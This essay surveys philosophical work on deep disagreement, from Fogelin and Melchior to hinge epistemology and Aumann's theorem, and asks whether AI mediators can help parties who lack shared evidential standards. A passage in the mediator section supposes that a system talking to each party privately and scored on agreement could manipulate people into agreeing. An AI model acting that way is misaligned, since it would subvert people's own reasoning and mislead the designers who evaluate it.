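# Can AI mediators help resolve disagreements that lack shared evidential standards?

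## Disagreements about what counts as evidence, and what an AI mediator does

In a deep disagreement, the parties clash over basic principles or over what counts as evidence, so they lack an agreed way to settle it. The philosopher Robert Fogelin introduced the term in 1985 and held that argument cannot settle such disputes. An AI mediator takes in the views of people who disagree and helps them find or clarify what they share. Since 2024, experiments have shown that language models can write statements that divided groups endorse. It is much less clear whether this can work for people who disagree about what counts as evidence.

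### The geologist and the creationist

A geologist puts the Earth's age at about four and a half billion years, and a young-Earth creationist puts it at about six thousand. The geologist trusts radiometric dating, which calculates ages from the decay of radioactive elements, while the creationist trusts a literal reading of the Bible.

He begins with meteorites, which formed along with the rest of the Solar System. In *Age of meteorites and the earth*, Patterson (1956) found that three independent radiometric methods gave meteorites the same age, within experimental error. The US Geological Survey cites measurements on more than 70 meteorites of different types and puts their formation between 4.53 and 4.58 billion years ago. For anyone who trusts the methods, this is close to conclusive, since independent methods seldom agree by accident. But she doubts radiometric dating itself, so she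 sees all three methods as examples of what is in dispute and can attribute their agreement to a shared fault.

So he turns to the Earth's own lead. The ratio of lead-207 to lead-206 changes as uranium decays, and geologists use the oldest lead ores to work out how long the change has taken. The sample is new and the calculation is cleverer, but it still infers time from radioactive decay. He then stops offering dates and defends the method, pointing out that laboratories have measured the decay rates and others have repeated the measurements. She can accept all those measurements and still deny that they reveal anything about a past that nobody observed.

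When she cites Genesis, he isn't persuaded either. He may well agree with her about what the text says, but he denies that it is a source on geology.

Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, explains why looking for evidence about the evidence does not help. People can always seek evidence that their evidence is accurate, or that it supports the conclusion, and then evidence about that. But both parties have to accept each new item, just as they had to accept the first. They need to agree on something at some point in the chain, and in these disagreements they never do.

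Some creationist organisations have put their standard in writing. The blog post *See No Evil, Hear No Evil, Speak No Evil* (2011) quotes the statement of faith of Answers in Genesis, a large creationist website, under which no claimed evidence in any field "can be valid if it contradicts the scriptural record". The Creation Research Society (2021), which describes its members as Christian men and women of science, affirms in its statement of belief that Noah's flood was a historical, worldwide event. If the creationist accepts the Answers in Genesis rule, she can reject the next meteorite as evidence before anyone has dated it.

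Melchior describes three small changes to the story that make the dispute easy to settle. The creationist might accept that one geological method can override scripture. The scientist might accept that one biblical passage can override scientific evidence. Or both might trust a third person, a religious leader who is also a trained geologist, and believe whatever that person reports. In each version the two still start out disagreeing about the age of the Earth, but they can settle the question by consulting a source they both accept.

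Real believers sometimes resemble these variants more than the original. In Christianity Today's *Anderson and Young Field Questions*, Young, a Christian geologist, takes the flood to be historical because the Bible indicates it, but rejects "flood geology", the attempt to explain rock formations by the flood, because the geological evidence contradicts it. A secular colleague could expect to make progress arguing with Young about sediments, but probably not about whether the flood happened at all. Two people can share an evidential standard (a rule, stated or not, about which sources and methods support a belief and how strongly) for one question but not for another.

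### Heat, stubbornness, duration and peers

How angry people get is a poor guide to how deeply they disagree. The geologist and the creationist may be old friends who argue calmly, while two economists who accept all the same figures may shout. Fogelin himself warned that a disagreement can be intense without being deep, as Melchior (2024) recalls in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*. Almagro (2024), in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, distinguishes the two and argues that most political discussions today are unproductive because they are deep conflicts, not because the parties disagree deeply. If that is right, a mediator could do a lot of good in politics by calming people down, but its success there would be only weak evidence that it could help resolve the geologist's disagreement with the creationist.

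Fogelin also set aside the person who is merely "dense or pig-headed", which an impartial spectator could establish. A stubborn person accepts the method but ignores the result, whereas the creationist and the geologist each follow their own standard consistently.

A dispute can last without being a deep disagreement, because the parties may know what would settle it but be unable to find out. Melchior imagines two people who recognise the same authority but cannot go and ask because they have run out of petrol. He also imagines a dispute that a decisive experiment would end, though no one can perform it yet. Ranalli (2018), in *What is Deep Disagreement?*, adds that although deep disagreements tend to persist, it does not follow that reasons could never end them.

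Peer disagreement is disagreement between people who are equally well informed and equally competent. The stock example is a restaurant bill. In Ranalli's version, Johnny thinks the total is $20, Maria thinks it is $22, and when they check the bill again, they find that Johnny is wrong. The puzzle is how much confidence each should lose before they check. In a deep disagreement, it is hard to say whether the parties are peers at all, because the geologist thinks that trusting Genesis makes anyone less competent on the subject, and the person who trusts Genesis thinks something similar of him. In *Cognitive peerhood, epistemic disdain, and affective polarisation*, Lavorerio argues that a deep disagreement involves many connected issues, including the proper way to resolve it, and that this may threaten the ordinary ability to disagree with someone without thinking them cognitively flawed.

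The topic of a disagreement does not determine whether it is deep, either. *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* points out that two people with broadly similar concepts of evidence can clash over the side effects of vaccines, and that not every quarrel about affirmative action is deep. One has to examine how systematic the difference is in the particular dispute.

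### Facts, methods and values

Ranalli gives a useful example for distinguishing these disagreements. Two people disagree about the age of a rock. One thinks it is old because of its mineral composition, and the other thinks it is younger because it lies on the surface. They disagree about a fact, but both accept geology, so further geological work should settle the question. A geologist and a creationist may dispute the same sentence about the same rock, but their underlying disagreement is about the age of the Earth and the methods for determining it. They lack a shared standard of evidence because they disagree about what that standard should be.

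Disputes over values are harder to classify, because only some of them lack a shared standard. Suppose two people agree on every medical fact about abortion and on how doctors establish such facts. Their shared standard for medical facts does not tell them what moral status a fetus has. They may still share a deeper moral principle from which to argue. Melchior thinks that parties to disputes over abortion and affirmative action plausibly do, even though these were Fogelin's own examples of deep disagreement. But they may also share no such principle. Ranalli notes that two people could both treat moral intuition as the basic way of finding moral truths and report opposite intuitions. To tell whether a particular dispute lacks a shared standard, one has to trace the argument back to its most basic premises.

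### Two definitions

One account defines deep disagreement as a clash of hinge commitments. The image comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*. Just as a door turns only if its hinges stay put, people can doubt and inquire only if some certainties stay fixed. His examples are mundane, such as that one has hands or has never been to the moon. Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, lists four properties of these commitments. People are as certain of them as of anything, do not choose them, seldom put them into words, and do not give them up in direct response to reasons. The Philosophers' Magazine applies the idea to the creationist, for whom the Bible's reliability on humankind and the cosmos is a hinge, as it is not for the scientifically informed person. This explains well why the argument about dates goes nowhere,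 but less well why both parties keep offering what they take to be evidence. Ranalli objects that if hinges lie wholly outside the reach of reasons, defenders of the account must explain why people so easily mistake them for things one can argue about.

The other account, Michael Lynch's, locates the clash in epistemic principles, which are general claims that some source or method is reliable. A principle is fundamental when nobody can defend it without relying on the source it recommends, as when someone defends eyesight by looking. For Lynch, a disagreement is deep when four conditions hold: the parties share a goal, such as knowing the truth about the past; their principles recommend different methods, which can yield incompatible beliefs; no further principle that both accept would decide between them; and each side can justify its principle only by circular reasoning. In the example,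 she holds that beliefs about the distant past should fit the holy book. According to the book, the Earth is young, so she concludes that it is. He holds that such beliefs should fit the historical and fossil record, and by the same form of inference he concludes that the Earth is old. Ranalli objects that the third condition makes deep disagreements irresolvable by definition, when whether they can be resolved should be something one finds out. Ranalli also objects that the account has trouble with moral disputes that do not seem to depend on any epistemic principle.

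### Whether the definition matters

Melchior thinks the debate over how to define "deep disagreement" is badly conducted. Philosophers can test a definition of knowledge against cases because speakers already have a concept of knowledge and can say when a definition misses it. In his view, speakers had no such concept of deep disagreement before Fogelin stipulated the term. Later writers do not even agree on the standard examples. Fogelin offered abortion and affirmative action, while many authors now offer creationism and conspiracy theories. Without shared intuitions, he argues, no one can show that a definition is wrong. Melchior would drop the term and study rationally irresolvable disagreement instead.

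Melchior's definition is roughly that two people rationally irresolvably disagree about a proposition *p* when they disagree about *p* and no evidence available to them would bring them to agree, given that each follows their own beliefs about what supports what, offers evidence honestly and does not try to mislead. This standard of rationality is subjective, so two people who both trusted a crystal ball could rationally resolve their dispute by consulting it. On an objective standard, a dispute about the age of the Earth does have a rational resolution, which is to accept what the scientific evidence supports, but a creationist following her own standards will not reach it. Melchior also holds the parties' standards fixed. If one of them moved into the other's culture and slowly absorbed its ideas of good evidence, the disagreement would disappear, but he would still call it irresolvable.

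Melchior's proposal offers a useful practical test, which is to look for a source that both parties accept. But his definition covers more than philosophers intended, since it includes two people who happen to reject each other's premises one by one, with no principle behind it. He therefore has to add that the interesting cases are systematic. He concedes that his arguments are not conclusive, and that someone might prefer to explain irresolvability by depth rather than depth by irresolvability.

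Arroyo (2025), in *Folk and Theoretical Concepts of Deep Disagreements*, disputes the premise that ordinary speakers have no concept of deep disagreement. Arroyo searched for the phrase and found more than 8,000 uses in *The Washington Post*, over 1,400 in the academic database JSTOR, and over 6,500 in books and newspapers from before Fogelin's article. The disputes that people call deep typically involve large groups, matter widely, are heated, resist argument, touch fundamental questions, spread into neighbouring topics and leave little middle ground. None of these traits is necessary, but a dispute with more of them is a better example. Arroyo argues that the philosophers' theories are hypotheses about what underlies these disputes, and compares them to doctors' accounts of hearing loss, a single complaint with several distinct causes. Some deep disagreements may come from hinges and others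 from epistemic principles, so the theories need not compete. Still others, perhaps including the dispute with flat-Earthers, may come only from bias and incompetence, in which case no theory of deep disagreement explains them.

The search totals show that the phrase is common. The claim that its users share a concept rests on Arroyo's reading of the sample, and "deep" may sometimes mean little more than "serious". But the list matters for anyone who tests a mediator, because it includes heat and polarisation, which Fogelin and Almagro separate from depth. An experimenter who picks topics that newspapers call deeply divisive may well end up with people who share all their evidential standards. *What deep disagreements are and are not* (2025) leaves open whether to defend one account, give up the category or accept several kinds, and Melchior's test works with any of these options.

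### What an AI mediator does

An AI mediator can do several different jobs, the most modest of which is to summarise. The system reads what each party has written and returns an account that both would recognise as fair. For the geologist and the creationist, a good summary would state that they differ about the age of the Earth because they differ about which source is authoritative about the distant past, a point that many real arguments never reach.

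An AI mediator can also draft a consensus statement, a short text meant to express what a group can jointly accept. It collects opinions, proposes a wording, takes criticisms and revises, roughly as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does. Participants then rate how far they agree with the text, and that rating is their endorsement. Our pair might both endorse the sentence "Schools should explain how scientists date rocks, and should treat religious pupils with respect" without either changing their view of the age of the Earth.

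The system can instead question one person at a time. Human mediators do this in caucus mediation, where they deal with each party privately and the parties do not talk to each other. An AI system could search for Melchior's shared source this way, by asking the creationist whether any geological finding could ever outweigh her reading of Genesis and asking the geologist what he would accept from a religious scholar.

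Mapping opinions suits large groups. People vote on many short statements, and software clusters those who vote alike and finds the statements that have support in every cluster. Nobody has to sign a joint text. A map of opinion on school science might show many people like Young, who share the creationist's faith but reject her geology.

These jobs all differ from persuasion, which Melchior defines in *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement* as doing something that leads another person to believe a proposition. A mediator, in principle, isn't trying to get either party to believe a particular proposition, and hasn't failed if both keep their original beliefs. The jobs also differ from judging, which means applying a standard and announcing who is right. A chatbot acts as a judge if it tells the geologist and the creationist that the Earth is about four and a half billion years old. It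 is correct, and anyone who wants to know the age should ask it, but it has applied the geologist's standard, and the creationist has no reason of her own to accept the ruling.

A mediator can gradually shift from one role to another. If a summary presents radiometric dating and Genesis in the same even tone, the geologist may object that treating them evenly is already a judgment. Private questions can also steer the person who answers them. Wittgenstein, thinking of missionaries, wrote that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". The Philosophers' Magazine describes the worry that manipulation starts to look justified where people believe rational means have run out. A system that speaks to each party alone has the opportunity to manipulate them, and it has an incentive to do so if its designers score it on agreement. If it gradually talked the creationist out of her standards, it would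 end the disagreement without resolving it in Melchior's sense.

Four positions bear on whether this kind of mediation can work on deep disagreements. Fogelin's followers hold that argument cannot settle them, so a mediator that relies on reasons could do very little. Their critics reply that reasons can still settle such disputes or at least narrow them. A more recent position, based on experiments rather than the theory of knowledge, is that AI can find common ground between opposed opinions. Others think AI should help people examine a disagreement rather than write their agreement for them.

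These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether results from disputes over public policy apply to people like the geologist and the creationist. The second is what happens to minority views when a system looks for wording that most people will endorse. The third is whether success means a jointly endorsed sentence, a changed belief, or a clearer understanding of why two people disagree, since a mediator may achieve one without the others.

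## The view that argument cannot settle such disagreements

The case for pessimism begins with an account of how arguments succeed. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, a reprint of his 1985 article), Fogelin imagines a man who explains his choice of road by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion tells him to go to the supermarket last instead, or the ice cream will melt. This one remark can settle the matter because both men know the local roads and prefer frozen ice cream to melted. Fogelin argues that such an exchange depends on shared beliefs and preferences that nobody mentions.

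Fogelin calls an exchange normal when the parties have broadly similar beliefs and preferences and share procedures for resolving disagreements. If two baseball fans disagree about whether Rod Carew hit more triples last year than George Brett, they look it up. The record book may be wrong, and there are ways to show that. But if a fan asks why anyone should trust record books at all, Fogelin thinks others would dismiss the challenge rather than answer it. The reliability of record books is a framework proposition, a background commitment that guides an argument and that people do not normally argue about.

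Even a simple inference relies on more shared background beliefs than it seems to. Turner and Wright, in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, describe students who find a professor's office open and empty. One points to a steaming cup of coffee on the desk, and they conclude that she will be back shortly. They are relying on many beliefs, including that coffee cools quickly, that cups of it don't materialise on desks, and that people don't leave coffee out to signal that they have gone home. Someone who lacked many of these beliefs would need something more like an education than another premise to follow the inference.

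Fogelin then argues that the vocabulary of argument depends on this background. Calling a man pig-headed assumes that he accepts the method, and calling him biased means saying that he has suppressed facts that count against his side. Both charges appeal to common ground, as does the claim to have proved something. Where the common ground is missing, people can go on saying "therefore" and "that proves it", but the words no longer serve their purpose. Fogelin holds that the conditions for having an argument do not exist in such cases, which is a stronger claim than that the arguments never end.

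### Abortion and quotas

Fogelin's first example is abortion, where people can agree on the medical facts and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. He adds that agreement on moral principles may not settle the question either. Two people who both hold that human life is sacred can still disagree about the fetus, because principles about how to treat beings with moral status do not determine which beings have it.

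The second is affirmative action quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair because they benefit some people who never suffered from prejudice, miss others who did, and burden people who never gained from discrimination. Supporters reply that the prejudice was directed at people as members of a group, so the group has a claim against the group that discriminated. The two sides could accept all the same history and statistics and still disagree, because opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin admits that he does not see how anyone could decide between these assumptions.

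Fogelin's example may be weaker than he needs. He reports in a note that, in his experience, everyone sees some force in the argument from individual rights, while many see little in the argument from group rights. If so, supporters of quotas already give some weight to their opponents' argument, and the two sides can at least argue about how much it deserves.

Fogelin also limits his claim in ways that readers sometimes forget. He does not say that deep disagreements are common, and he holds that as a context becomes less normal, argument becomes impossible only "to that extent". For example, a person who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases, and others can discuss leases with him perfectly well.

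### Bringing the principles into the open

The idea of bringing the background principles into the open and debating them directly loses its appeal for Fogelin once he imagines the conversation. It is an obvious remedy, and a mediator who questioned the geologist and the creationist separately would probably try it. In Fogelin's example, an opponent of abortion says that an immortal soul enters the egg at conception or very soon after. Asked why anyone should believe this, she appeals to a tradition based on revelation and sustained by faith. Her premise is therefore hard to test in isolation, because it belongs to "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions", along with models and ways of acting, most of which the questioner also rejects.

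Barris (2018), in *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity*, defends this reply. Critics point out that philosophy classes regularly debate framework propositions. Barris answers that these classes only appear to debate them. A framework proposition gets its role in argument from the other propositions and practices around it, so anyone who assesses it by outside standards begs the question. He thinks people can still come to understand such propositions by discussing them without trying to prove or refute them. A mediator could therefore help the geologist understand what Genesis means in the creationist's life, but not whether the creationist is right to rely on it.

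How much a mediator could hope to achieve depends on which of two ideas in Fogelin's paper one gives more weight. Arroyo (2024) argues in *What are Deep Disagreements?* that Fogelin conflated them without noticing. In what Arroyo calls the logical model, the parties disagree about an ultimate belief, one that no reason could justify or refute. In the dialectical model, every belief is open to justification, but the reasons each side offers are unacceptable to the other. Looking for reasons is pointless under the logical model, but under the dialectical model a patient mediator might find one that the other side would accept. Fogelin's reply about the soul fits the dialectical model, and it shows that the search is likely to be long, not that it must fail.

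Turner and Wright accept that discussion sometimes creates shared understanding, as in local disputes over whether taxpayers should fund a football stadium or whether a new light rail line is compatible with protecting the environment. In their view, success in these cases depends on how much the parties shared to begin with. When the parties share too little, their background itself has to change, and Turner and Wright think it is misleading to call that change an argument. A geology student accepts radiometric dating after years of lectures and laboratory work, and the creationist could in principle change her mind the same way, without being persuaded by any particular argument.

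### Hinges and the oracle

Fogelin credits his thesis to Wittgenstein. In sections 341 to 344 of *On Certainty*, where the image of the hinges appears, Wittgenstein says that exempting some things from doubt belongs to the logic of scientific investigation, and adds, "My life consists in my being content to accept many things." Fogelin infers that argument depends on the many things people accept in common. But these passages establish at most that each person needs some fixed points. It takes another argument to show that two people must share them before they can reason with each other.

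The passages that Fogelin quotes at greater length, sections 608 to 612, do concern two parties. Wittgenstein asks whether it is wrong to be guided by physics, and suggests that this is just what people call a good ground. He then imagines people who consult an oracle instead. If we call this wrong, he asks, aren't we using our own language-game as a base from which to combat theirs? (A language-game is a practice of using words together with the activities that give them their point.) Where two irreconcilable principles really meet, each man declares the other "a fool and heretic". Wittgenstein says that he would certainly give the oracle's followers reasons, but he asks how far the reasons would go. In the remark about missionaries, he says that persuasion comes after reasons.

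Wittgenstein puts much of this as questions, and he allows that reasons help up to a point. Fogelin is blunter. Asked what rational procedures could resolve a deep disagreement, he answers "NONE", in capitals. Supporting an answer that strong requires explaining why reasons cannot settle the disagreement.

### Defending a source by relying on it

Work on epistemic circularity gives the most precise account of this view. Suppose someone wants to show that her eyesight is reliable. She would naturally check its record and argue that, because what her eyes indicated was true on many past occasions, they are generally reliable. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, point out that nothing is wrong with the logic, since the conclusion does not appear among the premises. The trouble is that she relied on her eyesight to learn that what her eyes indicated was true.

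The philosopher William Alston, whose work Lynch and Silva examine, held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion for someone who already trusts her eyes. But it cannot help anyone who doubts them. *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement* illustrates this with a driver who tries to show that her fuel gauge works by reading it repeatedly. A passenger who doubts the gauge will doubt every reading. She could convince him by checking the tank with a dipstick, but only if he trusts dipsticks. Fundamental epistemic principles concern basic sources, which have no such independent check, and Lynch and Silva argue that nobody can defend such a principle to a person who challenges it.

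To illustrate the symmetry, Lynch and Silva imagine Susan and Sally, who look out at the same lake. Susan believes there is a lake. Sally always concludes from such experiences that she is in the Matrix and there is no lake, but she acts as if there were one and so gets by well. Susan can cite the past successes of her way of forming beliefs, but Sally can do the same for hers, and each woman's record looks perfect to her. They think nobody could blame Susan for losing some confidence in her senses as a result, even if her argument does justify her trust in them.

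Kappel (2021), in *Higher Order Evidence and Deep Disagreement*, takes a different view of how people should respond to deep disagreement. He thinks people who disagree should usually move their views closer together, but not when both understand that the disagreement is deep. Yet he accepts the argument from circularity, and he explains why even intelligent and consistent people can keep disagreeing about which sources to trust. Whether a source is reliable depends on what the world is like, so people choose their sources partly on the basis of beliefs they got from those sources. A creationist can trust science on most questions and still hold, without contradicting herself, that the origin of life is too profound for its methods.

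None of this implies that the two sides are equally right. In Kappel's view, one party may know the answer from a reliable source while the other is mistaken. The geologist can know the age of the Earth without being able to prove it to someone who rejects his methods. An externalist view of knowledge does not require people to be able to show that their sources are reliable. *The Problem of Deep Disagreement* notes that, on this view, a deep disagreement may be no more than an unfortunate failure of communication. A mediator would still have to address that failure.

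The argument from circularity is convincing, but it applies only to sources that are basic for the people concerned. Radiometric dating is not basic, since a geologist can defend it with laboratory measurements and general physics. The creationist also relies on her eyes and on ordinary physics whenever she drives a car. The principle they dispute is narrower, something like whether physical traces outrank scripture on questions about the distant past. That principle is basic only if nothing else they both accept bears on it, which takes work to show. Lynch himself, in a passage that Arroyo quotes, calls most disagreements over epistemic principles "relatively shallow", because appeals to shared principles could resolve them given enough time.

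### Stronger claims about frameworks

If the creationist's commitment to Genesis is a hinge, even a shared premise may not help. Johnson (2025), in *Belief beyond reason*, defines a hinge commitment as a maximally certain attitude towards a proposition, held as part of a person's way of handling evidence. An evangelical Protestant committed to the Bible being the word of God rules out the possibility that it misleads, and can treat a question as closed once she finds the answer in scripture. Someone committed to scientific method similarly rules out supernatural explanations. On Johnson's account, information counts as evidence only relative to such a perspective. Wittgenstein describes a community who believe that people travel to the moon in their sleep. They could take a remembered dream as evidence of a visit, but Wittgenstein could not.

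Johnson explains why hinges are hard to change with his rational grounding principle, which requires that a person already be more certain of the grounds for believing or doubting something than of the thing itself. If I am surer that I have hands than that my eyes work, it makes no sense to check for hands by looking. Nothing can be more certain to a person than a maximally certain commitment, so nothing can give them direct grounds to doubt it, even if it is false and the evidence against it is true. Johnson concludes that deep disagreements cannot be directly resolved by rational means.

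The conclusion follows, but mainly because Johnson defines hinges as maximally certain. A particular creationist may not be as sure of Genesis as she is of her own hands, and many believers would probably hesitate to say they were. Johnson offers his account as a proof of concept and does not claim to refute its rivals. He also says that people acquire many of their hinges from teachers and upbringing, which suggests that they could acquire different ones in a similar way.

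Barris goes further than Johnson or Fogelin. Drawing on Peter Winch, a philosopher of social science, he points out that a mark on paper is a vote only in a society with elections, and that someone who had never encountered elections could make no sense of voting. He concludes that in a deep disagreement, neither side's framework makes sense within the other's. On his view, when one party seems to understand the other's statements, she has only translated them into terms of her own that do not fit. Barris does see a way out, though he admits that it is not straightforwardly rational. He argues that the failure to make sense of each other is so complete that it undermines its own meaning as a failure, which leaves room for resolutions that neither side could have foreseen.

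If Barris were right, a mediator could not produce even a modest summary, because two people who both called it fair would each have misread it. But the geologist can predict fairly accurately what the creationist will say about the next meteorite and explain why he trusts his instruments, which is good evidence that she understands him. And if they meant entirely different things by "the Earth is young", she would not contradict him by denying it. Barris himself expects that Fogelin would reject this more extreme view. The weaker claim, that each can understand the other's reasons without accepting them as reasons, is enough to support pessimism about argument.

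### The same report, opposite conclusions

This can happen to two people who reason without error. For example, Anna and Ben each give a claim *p* a probability of 0.5, and both hear a source say that *p* is true. They disagree only about how reliable the source is. Anna thinks the source had a 0.9 probability of saying this if *p* is true and 0.1 if *p* is false. Ben thinks the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, perhaps because he believes the source tends to promote falsehoods.

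Bayes' rule gives the new probability of *p* as the chance that *p* is true and they hear the report, divided by the total chance that they hear the report. For Anna, that is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90. For Ben, it is (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.33. The source then reports *p* a second time, and Anna and Ben both treat the two reports as independent conditional on whether *p* is true.

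| Probability of *p* | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one report | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| After two reports | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Anna and Ben agreed completely about *p* until they heard the same evidence. Each report multiplies Anna's odds on *p* by nine and halves Ben's, so further reports will widen the gap until she is nearly certain that *p* is true and he is nearly certain that it is false. The disagreement could last even if Ben distrusted the source less. A creationist, for example, might think that laboratories will report an old Earth whatever its true age. If she started at 0.5, she would stay there however many such reports she heard.

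This view may seem to conflict with a theorem that Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have quite different information. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. In Aumann's illustration, two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

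The proof uses the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people, called *E*. The first person's possible states of information divide *E* into pieces, and her probability for the disputed claim is the same in every piece because that probability is common knowledge. The claim's probability given *E* is an average of its probabilities in the pieces, so it equals her probability. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Since they share a prior, the claim has only one probability given *E*, so their probabilities are equal.

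Anna and Ben do not satisfy the last step. A common prior in Aumann's sense covers every possible state of the world, including what sources will report in each. Before hearing anything, Anna assigns a probability of 0.45 to "*p* is true and the source reports it" and 0.05 to "*p* is false and the source reports it". Ben assigns 0.15 and 0.30. They share a prior on *p*, but not on how the report relates to *p*, so the theorem does not apply to them. After the report, they can announce probabilities of 0.90 and 0.33 for *p*, trust each other's sincerity completely and have no reason to change their estimates. Anna already knew what Ben had heard and how he would read it, so she learns nothing new from his number.

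Aumann remarks that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense when they are implicitly exchanging information, but not when the differences in their priors are "innate". In terms of the theorem, people with different evidential standards have different priors, because a standard includes a view about what a source would report if a claim were true and if it were false.

Experience may not give people a common prior, even if they see the same evidence. It is a standard result that two people who start with different opinions will converge if they see enough informative evidence, as long as neither rules out the truth. But this result assumes that they know how the evidence relates to the question. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) relaxed this assumption. Two people watch the same endless sequence of two-valued signals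 and try to learn which of two states the world is in. Each is almost sure, but not completely sure, how often a given signal appears in each state. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for every version of the standard model, some vanishingly small uncertainty of this kind leaves the two with substantially different beliefs, even after infinitely many signals.

Both people learn from the signals how often each value appears, but not which state produces that frequency. Small differences in their initial views about this can determine what they conclude. Each person can be nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other will not. A little uncertainty about what signals mean is often sensible. For example, radioactive residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site in the country suggests faulty instruments.

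Whether disagreement lasts here depends on how much probability people give to unlikely frequencies. Small uncertainty can cause lasting disagreement under a polynomial distribution such as the Pareto, which gives extreme values a fair amount of probability, but not under a normal distribution. Even when the two people end up disagreeing, they can hold similar beliefs for long periods first. The result also counts against using a disagreement's persistence to test how deep it is, since these two people differ very little at the start and may never agree.

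### What is left for a mediator

These arguments apply to human and AI mediators alike. Suppose a mediator hears that Anna is at 0.90 and Ben at 0.33. It could propose the midpoint, about 0.62, but neither Anna's nor Ben's view of the source supports that number. It could decide that Anna is right about the source, but then it has adopted her standard and become a judge. A language model may have read more geology and theology than any person alive, and may well know which standard is better, but it still lacks a third standard that both parties accept. Johnson argues that there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank whole systems of evidence, and that declaring them equally valid would also require one. A mediator that treats the two sides as equals therefore faces the same problem.

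An AI mediator can still pass on information. If Ben distrusted the source only because he had confused it with another, the mediator could tell him so, and he would revise his numbers by his own standards. It can also look for premises that the parties share without realising it. In both cases, it would discover that the disagreement was less deep than it seemed.

Suppose instead that the mediator finds no such premise, but the creationist still changes her mind after talking with it. Lynch and Silva hold that one person gives another a reason only if the other, reasoning consistently from her own epistemic and logical principles, would recognise it as a reason. On this definition, the mediator has given the creationist a reason if she can trace her new belief to principles she held before the conversation. Otherwise, it may have persuaded her in Wittgenstein's sense, even if it was polite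 and accurate.

Trust complicates the test. *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement* describes people who believe a claim simply because a speaker says it, often without considering whether the speaker is reliable. If the creationist and the geologist both had good reason to trust an AI mediator beforehand, it would be a shared source, like the religious leader who is also a geologist. But if trust grew during the conversation because the system was fluent and patient, that trust would be part of what needs explaining.

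Fogelin asks what would be wrong with using persuasion from the start, if people will have to fall back on it anyway. He answers that people in a normal argument claim to rely on ground that both sides can accept, and others can hold them responsible for that claim. The same applies to a mediator that presents its suggestions as reasons. It should be able to say which of the creationist's own commitments each suggestion relies on, and to acknowledge when a suggestion relies on none of them.

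Turner and Wright distinguish a modest claim from a radical one in Fogelin's thesis, and the distinction also affects how pessimistic one should be about mediation. The modest claim is that argument cannot settle deep disagreements. The radical claim, which Fogelin makes in the last sentence of his paper, is that they cannot be rationally resolved at all. Nearly everything he says supports the modest claim, which leaves room for a reasonable response that the parties did not reach by arguing with each other, such as Richard Feldman's proposal that both should suspend judgment.

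## The view that reasons can still settle or narrow them

If the geologist and the creationist took Feldman's advice and suspended judgment about the age of the Earth, they would no longer disagree, though neither would have an answer. Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), counts this as resolving the disagreement without resolving the issue. When two people disagree about a claim, the rational outcome can be that both believe it, both reject it or both suspend judgment.

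His example is a dispute about who won baseball's 1955 World Series. Each person cites an encyclopedia, and the two books turn out to be equally trustworthy but name different winners. Both people should suspend judgment until someone finds a reason to distrust one of the books, regardless of which book each read first or whether one of them has a bet on the answer.

Feldman thinks the same holds for framework propositions such as "Groups have moral standing". A person's total evidence either supports the proposition, counts against it or is neutral, and in each case there is a rational attitude to take. He uses "evidence" broadly enough to include the models and styles of thinking Fogelin had in mind. A disagreement can be rationally resolved if the arguments and evidence could be presented in some way that would make agreement the rational response. This doesn't depend on whether people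 actually agree, since stubborn people may never do so and gullible people may agree for bad reasons.

Someone might object that a person's framework determines what counts as support. If so, only people who already think groups can have moral claims would see past mistreatment of a group as a reason for quotas. Feldman answers that people can discuss what supports what, and can suspend judgment on that question too if they find no basis for choosing an answer.

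On his view, the evidence about the age of the Earth isn't neutral, so the geologist should keep his belief and the creationist should change hers. That is correct, but Melchior had already granted that an objective standard settles such disputes. Both baseball fans respect both encyclopedias, but the creationist doesn't treat the laboratory as a second authority alongside Genesis. If the conversation turns to what counts as evidence for what, she will appeal to Genesis there too.

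Suspending judgment is also harder to justify if her trust in Genesis is a hinge. *Suspension of judgment, hinge style* points out that, for hinge theorists, every justified attitude depends on taking some hinge for granted. Trust in one's senses can support believing a claim at one time and denying it at another, because both are views about how the world is. Suspending judgment is not such a view, so it is unclear which hinge could support it.

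The advice to suspend judgment looks better suited to some moral disputes, where neither side may have strong evidence for its first principles. Feldman admits that even in these disputes, people have to act and governments have to adopt policies. For example, a legislature that suspends judgment about group rights still has to vote on quotas.

### Arguing without neutral ground

Fogelin assumed that people need common ground before they can argue, but Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, treats shared belief as something that argument produces. People can retreat to premises that both sides accept, but they can also bring out hidden strengths in their own view and hidden weaknesses in the other, and may have to revise their position as they discover problems. Lugg denies that this begs the question. People beg the question when they repeat a consideration that the other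 side has already challenged, but not when they offer a new one that the other side may challenge later.

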